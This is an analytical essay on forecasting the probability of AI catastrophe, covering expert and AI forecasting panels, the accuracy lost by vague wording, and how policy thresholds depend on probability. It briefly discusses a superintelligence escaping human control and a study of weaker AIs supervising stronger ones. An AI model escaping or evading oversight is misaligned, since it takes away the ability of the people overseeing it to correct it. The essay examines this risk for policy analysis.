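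A later LEAP question avoids the problem. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists gave the probability that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists. That will either happen or not, so the median answer of 80% is a probability, although it is the probability of a vote among panellists.

### Slow and rapid worlds

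In May and June 2026, the panel's experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. They gave estimates for a scenario of slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and for one of rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The conditional figures in the table come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and the unconditional ones from *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), both by the Forecasting Research Institute.

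| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The conditional figures are more useful than the overall ones, because panels have a poor record on the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. His example is that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

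If the experts underestimated progress, their overall figures are too low even if every conditional figure is right. A reader can correct for this by changing the probability of each scenario. The overall 2% for 2050 is a quarter of the way from the 1% for slow progress to the 5% for rapid progress, which roughly implies a 25% chance of rapid progress (this ignores a middle scenario, and medians don't combine exactly). With a 75% chance of rapid progress, the risk by 2050 would be about 4%.

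The table doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by 2100 from 10% to 2%, because progress might be rapid mainly in worlds where governments regulate lightly, and some of the extra danger would then come from weak regulation. Karger and Monrad's team explain the same problem with face masks. Governments are more likely to require masks in a bad epidemic, so a forecaster who believes that masks save lives could still expect more deaths if there is a mandate. The team proposes asking what would happen if a government imposed the policy immediately and nothing else changed. That question doesn't fit LEAP's scenarios, which describe what AI can do in 2030, because no government can simply impose a level of AI capability.

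### Forecasters that don't get tired

On 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon resigned, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models make the forecasts. Harford describes this project in his column on P(doom). AIRO uses the four models with the highest scores on an index of AI capability, with no more than one from each family. The first four were GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, and Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic. Every week each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The published figure is the median of the four.

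In the first forecasts, the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Harford gives the 2050 figure as less than 5%, perhaps because he looked at a different week's forecasts. The models' forecast for a catastrophe on that scale from any cause was 8.5% by 2050, compared with 4.2% from LEAP's experts.

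The institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on its general forecasting test in July 2026, which is a reasonable argument for taking AI forecasts seriously. But Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI about a year earlier, it did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The people he spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. AIRO also relies on questions of this kind. When each model assumed that AI capability would reach the top quarter of its own forecast for March 2027, the estimated risk of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.7%.

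Adding more models provides less information than one might hope. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* found that models' answers to ESPAI's extinction question had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers' answers. The models' answers may be similar because they were trained on much the same text, which includes many people's estimates of 10%. AIRO's four models differ more than that would suggest, with estimates ranging from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra) by 2050, so its median depends a good deal on which four it uses.

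### From a thousand deaths to 800 million

AIRO also covers smaller harms. Harford says its scale runs from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of humanity. He thinks this is an advantage because we can observe the smaller losses and might learn something from them about the larger risks.

Suppose the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people is 10% over some period. A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, which is nearly six factors of ten above 1,000. If the chance halves with each factor of ten, the chance of a disaster that large is about 0.17%. If it falls to a third each time, the chance is about 0.015%, or 11 times lower. A few decades of data on disasters with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 deaths would help show which pattern is closer. titotal's warning about terrorism applies here too, since the estimate depends almost entirely on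 disasters of sizes that nobody has observed.

Another problem with AIRO's scale is that the catastrophe at the top is defined only by deaths, while a harm can reach any lower threshold through deaths, illness or financial damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. A cyberattack that cost $220 billion and killed nobody would count the same as a disaster that killed 100,000 people, but we would learn very little from it about how quickly disasters become rarer as the death toll rises.

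The extrapolation also fails if the largest disasters have different causes from the small ones. LEAP's forecasters expected a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage to come most often from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Hubinger worries about a superintelligence escaping human control, which might happen without any small disasters beforehand. In that case, neither a clean safety record nor a long series of power cuts would be a good guide to the chance of a takeover.

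A small disaster can make a large one less likely. Some LEAP panellists expected warning events to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A small disaster would be evidence that AI is dangerous but also a reason for it to become safer, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

The panels' answers suggest that people don't treat the two kinds of harm as closely related. LEAP's superforecasters gave a 70% chance of the smaller disaster by 2050, more than the experts' 62%. But in 2022, a group of superforecasters gave a much lower chance of extinction than the AI specialists did.

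Small harms are probably more useful for telling which scenario we are in. LEAP's experts expect cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. A total of $75 billion would be a reason to give more weight to the rapid column of the table. This inference depends on the experts being roughly right about crime, not on any assumption about how disasters grow.

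Even simple events can be hard to score. The panel gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

### Who joins a panel?

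Someone who thinks a probability of AI catastrophe is meaningless is unlikely to sign up to forecast it. The institute recruited for its tournament partly through a forum post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which asked volunteers to first answer questions about their views on existential risk. Hubert Dreyfus, who called a much shorter questionnaire a waste of time, would probably not have answered them. About 42% of the experts who took part had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement consider extinction an urgent problem.

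Forecasting panels have the same nonresponse bias as surveys, which can arise when people decline to join or drop out. We don't know what the experts who left the tournament thought about AI. They may just have been busy, since forecasting was an unusual task on top of their regular work, whereas many superforecasters did it as a hobby.

LEAP recruited more broadly, and its early results showed few differences between economists, computer scientists, company staff and policy researchers. This is some evidence that the mix of professions doesn't drive the answers, though people in any of those professions could have declined to take part because of their opinions. LEAP has also kept many of its roughly 400 experts and superforecasters, 264 of whom completed both the first round and the eighth, nine months later.

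AI forecasters would give a probability for every question, but if Hassabis declined to give one, we still wouldn't know what he thinks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) presents its AI forecasts as a supplement to asking people.

Panels could still make refusal less damaging, because a reluctant expert can answer most of a panel's questions without giving a P(doom). Hassabis already forecasts when human-level AI will arrive, and could presumably also forecast cybercrime or government restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to questions whose answers we will learn. All three could answer every question except the chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid, but that figure matters most. For the reader who gave rapid progress a 75% chance, that scenario accounts for 3.75 of the 4 percentage points of risk by 2050.

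## What does a missing number cost the people who must decide?

A government can't postpone every decision about AI until experts agree on the odds of catastrophe. Suppose it is considering a precaution that costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 50. If the probability of that loss is p, doing nothing has an expected loss of 50p, so the precaution is worth taking when p is above 2%. If it removed only 40% of the danger, p would have to be above 5%, because 1 ÷ (0.4 × 50) = 0.05.

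Buying the precaution makes sense if the risk is above that 2%, and declining it makes sense if the risk is below, so the government acts as if the risk were on one side or the other even if nobody in the room has mentioned a probability. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, go further and call it "logically impossible" to support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is likely enough to justify the costs. That is slightly too strong, since a minister might reject the precaution because nobody has given the public a good argument for it, without believing anything about p. But if the risk is above 2%, her decision has a higher expected cost than the alternative, whatever her reason.

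An official who needs to know only whether the risk is above 2% could use some of the statements people have made about AI but not others. (The table ignores differences in deadlines and definitions.)

| Statement | What an official who believed it would do |
|---|---|
| Hubinger: over 10% | Buy the precaution |
| Hinton: 10–20% | Buy it |
| LeCun: below 0.01% | Not buy it |
| A range of 1–20% | Can't tell |
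| Hassabis: "definitely non-zero" | Can't tell |

If a decision depends on whether the risk is above or below 2%, a range helps only if all of it lies on one side of 2%. "Between 3% and 60%" is therefore more useful than "between 1% and 3%", even though it is much vaguer. Someone who has no P(doom) might still be able to say which side of 2% the risk is on.

Real thresholds can be far lower. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess new rules. At that rate, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $4.4 quadrillion. A $100 billion precaution that removed the danger completely would be worth the money if the risk were above about 1 in 44,000, and LeCun's upper limit is more than four times that. But no such precaution is available. If the $100 billion removed only a hundredth of the danger, the threshold would rise to 0.23%,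 and LeCun's and Hubinger's estimates would again fall on opposite sides of it. An official therefore needs to know how well a precaution works at least as much as she needs a P(doom).

### What officials don't hear

If some experts decline to give figures, officials hear only the figures of the rest. Suppose four experts privately put the risk at 0.5%, 1%, 1% and 15%, and only the last will say so publicly. An official who acts on risks above 2% would take the precaution, although the other three experts put the risk too low to justify it. If she had heard only the 0.5% estimate, she would not have known that another expert put the risk at 15%.

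When climate reports left out similar numbers, readers filled the gaps themselves, taking 59 cm as a ceiling on sea-level rise and RCP8.5 as business as usual. There is less evidence about the effect of missing numbers for AI. Newspapers' lists of P(doom)s leave out people like Hassabis, but nobody has measured how much this has influenced governments. Officials can also use surveys, which include thousands of researchers who would not volunteer a figure to a journalist.

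Ranking dangers requires more information than deciding on one precaution. Suppose the government has only 1 unit to spend, and a pandemic programme at the same price would avert an expected loss of 3. The AI precaution is the better purchase only if 50p is more than 3, so the threshold rises from 2% to 6%. An estimate of 3–5% would justify the AI precaution if it were the only option, but would favour the pandemic programme when the official must choose between them. Without an estimate, she can only go by which danger seems worse to her.

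Limits on risk also need numbers. American guidance on aircraft design says that a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which it defines as about one in a billion per flight hour. A manufacturer and a regulator can still disagree about whether a wing meets that standard, but without the number they could also disagree about what the standard is, as Kent's colleagues did about the meaning of "serious possibility".

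President Kennedy faced the same problem before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Friedman's team recounts that the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success, but told Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report expected people to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. The Joint Chiefs had an estimate and left it out, so the case shows the risk of replacing a number with a phrase. It is less relevant to Hassabis, who says he has no number.

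Vague statements also make it impossible to find out who is good at forecasting, because someone who says that AI "could" cause a disaster can never be proved wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, argue for tournaments that require numerical forecasts, partly because these reveal that some people are consistently more accurate than others. This matters little for extinction itself, since nobody could score a forecast of 10% either. It becomes a serious problem when people also refuse to forecast smaller events, such as an AI accident that kills a thousand people. Without numbers, nobody can track how people's opinions change, either.

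### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

The best measurement of what is lost through vagueness comes from Friedman and his colleagues, including Tetlock. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers gave percentages in answer to 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Friedman's team then rounded those percentages to imitate the vaguer language that intelligence analysts use.

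The team divided the scale from 0% to 100% into two bins and moved every forecast to the middle of its bin, to imitate phrases like "we judge", which imply only that something is probably true. They repeated this with three bins, for low, moderate and high confidence, and with seven, for a list of phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain". They then compared Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so higher scores are worse. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to events that happen 1% of the time, her expected score is 0.0099. Rounding her forecast to about 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal bins, raises that score by 36%, to 0.0135.

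| Forecasts rounded to | Average growth in error, all forecasters | Average growth in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two bins | 31.4% | 562% |
| Three bins | 11.8% | 236% |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Seven unequal bins (US intelligence guidelines of 2015) | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The median loss from using two bins was 142% for superforecasters and 22% for forecasters in general, partly because the superforecasters' errors were tiny to begin with. The last row is fairly good news for people who prefer words, since most forecasters lost almost no accuracy with seven well-chosen phrases. But that result depends on the reader knowing exactly which range each phrase stands for. Kennedy didn't, so the loss in real life is probably larger.

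Seven equal bins would be too coarse for comparing P(doom)s. The lowest bin runs from 0% to 14%, so it contains LeCun's estimate, and also Hubinger's if he meant only slightly more than 10%. Rounding to the middle of the bin would turn both into 7%, and the official with a threshold of 2% would buy the precaution on either man's advice.

It isn't clear that people can make equally fine distinctions about extinction. The average forecast in the tournament came only 76 days before its question closed, and the volunteers could learn from their results, which nobody forecasting extinction can do. Volunteers who had answered more questions or received an hour of training made finer distinctions, while education and skill with numbers made little difference.

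The results for low probabilities are also mixed. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which has an interest in forecasting mass killings, Friedman noted that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. That fits the results for superforecasters, whose error grew by 86% when the team rounded their forecasts in the lowest of the seven bins. For forecasters as a whole, the average error in that bin grew by 3.4%, but the median error shrank slightly. Under a scoring rule that penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily, rounding made these forecasts more accurate. So when an ordinary forecaster writes 1%, "remote" may be the better forecast. An estimate of 0.01% for AI catastrophe is even more extreme, and nobody has been shown to have a superforecaster's skill at predicting extinction.

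### "Probability: unlikely"

Companies can mostly comply with rules on AI risk without giving a numerical probability of disaster. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign the code to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but lets them do so in words. One of its examples of an acceptable answer is "probability: unlikely" beside "impact: high". Companies decide whether a risk is acceptable by defining tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and they leave a safety margin.

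The same companies do have to forecast when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and forecasts. So a company could give detailed odds on when a dangerous model will arrive but use only a word to describe how likely it is to do harm. Hassabis did much the same when he spoke to Fridman.

A bill that Anthropic drafted for American lawmakers sets numerical thresholds for the severity of a harm but not for its probability. The government could block a model that would "imminently risk" killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. Two regulators could agree that a model had a 1% chance of killing more than 50 people within a month and still disagree about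 whether to block it.

AI companies' own safety policies also usually use capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies in 2025. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to release a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, placed a model in the higher "Critical" category for the first time, because with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

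Engineers can test whether a model has such an ability, which is a big advantage over P(doom). But the category doesn't determine how good the safeguards need to be. Suppose a model without safeguards would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Safeguards that prevent 90% of such disasters would leave a risk of 0.5%, and safeguards that prevent 99% would leave 0.05%. Either risk might count as "sufficiently minimized".

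OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its framework was out of date and began rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The following month, the company said it was working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about how risky a system is. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

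For now, OpenAI can quantify its safeguards more easily than the danger. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company can stop a model's output during research within 35 seconds of an order. An inspector could time that. To estimate the probability of disaster, she would also need to know how often a model will do something dangerous, whether anyone will notice in time to give the order, and how much damage the model can do in 35 seconds.

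In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation. The first is to require risk assessments, and the others are outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and control over the general pace of development. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what companies and governments do. Researchers can still give separate probabilities of disaster for good and bad choices, and this dependence is a reason to do so.

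Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. "Very small" could mean 1% or one in a million, and without knowing which, outsiders can't tell how close the company is to stopping. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. A compulsory risk assessment could test that optimism, but not if companies could answer "unlikely" instead of giving a number, as they can in Europe.

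### Three in a million

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for AI safety, told the *Guardian* in May 2025 that companies should calculate the percentage chance of losing control of a superintelligence, and that feeling good about their safeguards wasn't enough. He hoped that if several companies' estimates agreed, governments would become willing to set global safety rules.

Tegmark called this percentage the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. Some physicists on the project had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. AI rules lack this kind of limit. But Compton's figure may never have been real, since Hans Bethe, who led the project's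 theoretical physicists, later insisted that they had ruled out ignition altogether.

Tegmark's own estimate was about 90%. He and three students had studied whether a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one in four kinds of game, using ratings like those in chess. With a gap of 400 points between the two, the supervisor succeeded in 52% of debates but in only 9–14% of cases in the other three games. These results are evidence about supervision, but they can't by themselves support a figure for losing control of the world, because that depends on how large the gap will be, which game is most like reality and what other safeguards people use. Compton's colleagues, unlike Tegmark, could calculate with known laws of physics.

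If the law required companies to calculate their own odds, they would have a strong motive to reach a low figure. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The fleet eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers' figure had made a dangerous machine look safe, but it was also specific enough for Feynman to challenge. He pointed out that it implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one, which he could not have calculated if the managers had just said "very unlikely".

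### The price of an answer

Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on AI catastrophe does more harm than leaving it out. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they complain that experts convert vague fears into "pseudo-precise numbers", which policymakers then convert back into vague fears. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 3%, but a quarter of them put it at 0.25% or less and another quarter at 12% or more. An official who heard only the median would not know how much they disagreed.

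This matters most when the policy is drastic. Suppose that halting AI development would cost Americans $20 trillion and remove the danger completely. With $4.4 quadrillion at stake, a halt would be worth the cost if the risk were above about 0.45%. The AI experts' median would justify it, but the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would not. The decision would then depend on which panel the government consulted, and neither panel could show that its figure was right. If officials also count all the people who might ever be born, the loss becomes so large that almost any probability above zero would justify a halt, so saying "non-zero" instead of 3% does not guard against this reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell is reason enough to believe in God.

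In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether numerical probabilities mislead national security professionals. Decision-makers who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more inclined to gather more information than those who received them in words. That counts against the fear that a percentage makes officials reckless. But when people had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. So false precision may be a greater danger for the expert who gives a P(doom) than for the official who hears it.

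People's estimates also shift toward the first figure they hear. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though everyone could see that the wheel had nothing to do with the question. A figure from a leading AI researcher seems relevant, so it could easily have a stronger effect.

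Experts are vulnerable to this as well. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the tournament's published medians will influence later forecasters, especially if organisers reward them for predicting one another's answers. Suppose one forecaster believes 0.1% and another believes 20%, and both move halfway towards a published 3%, to 1.55% and 11.5%. The gap between their estimates has shrunk from a factor of 200 to a factor of about seven, though neither has learned anything about AI. An official might mistake this for a growing consensus.

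A percentage can also give its author more authority than the reasoning behind it deserves. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that the tournament's participants gave and found mostly casual speculation that anyone might offer. One explanation was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. People who read only the medians wouldn't know how speculative the reasoning was. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want forecasters to publish their methods and evidence along with their figures, and they praise the tournament for doing so. This helps officials who have time to read a long report, but most people came across Hubinger's figure in a headline.

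Most of these harms arise when people repeat a number without its range or the reasons for it. Officials can reduce these harms by asking several experts for their ranges before any of them has heard the others' figures. Newspapers could still print the most frightening answer.

### Policies that need no number

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Such policies exist, and a government can choose them without estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. For example, if better computer security costs 1 unit and prevents 1.2 units of losses from ordinary crime, a government should buy it even if that chance is zero.

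But a government that bought only policies of this kind would be assuming a probability of catastrophe without stating it. Suppose another precaution also costs 1 unit, prevents 0.5 units of ordinary harm and would avert the catastrophe that costs 50. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the precaution is worth buying when 0.5 + 50p is more than 1, which means when p is above 1%. A government that rejects it because the ordinary benefits don't cover the cost is acting as if the risk were below 1%.

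Choosing a waiting period also depends on a probability, even if nobody states one. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days on its own. Suppose that extending the wait to 75 days costs 1 unit, and that the extra testing would catch one dangerous model in five before it caused a loss of 1,000 units. The extension is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.5%, because 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1,000) = 0.005. The two waiting periods could still reflect the same belief about the risk. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, but under a law they would all wait, so the longer delay would cost each of them less and could be worthwhile at a lower risk.

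Some people would allow no new model until its developer has shown that it is safe. Someone would still have to estimate the risk, because no developer can prove that it is zero. The developer would make that estimate instead of the government, and would face the same temptation as NASA's managers. The government would also have to decide whether a risk of one in a thousand is low enough or whether to require one in a million.

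Cheap measures come closest to not needing an agreed probability. Suppose that placing inspectors inside AI companies costs 0.01 units and has a one in ten chance of averting the loss of 50 units. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.2%. LeCun would still vote against it. But the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both above that threshold, so the two groups could support the inspectors without resolving a disagreement that four months of debate had barely changed.
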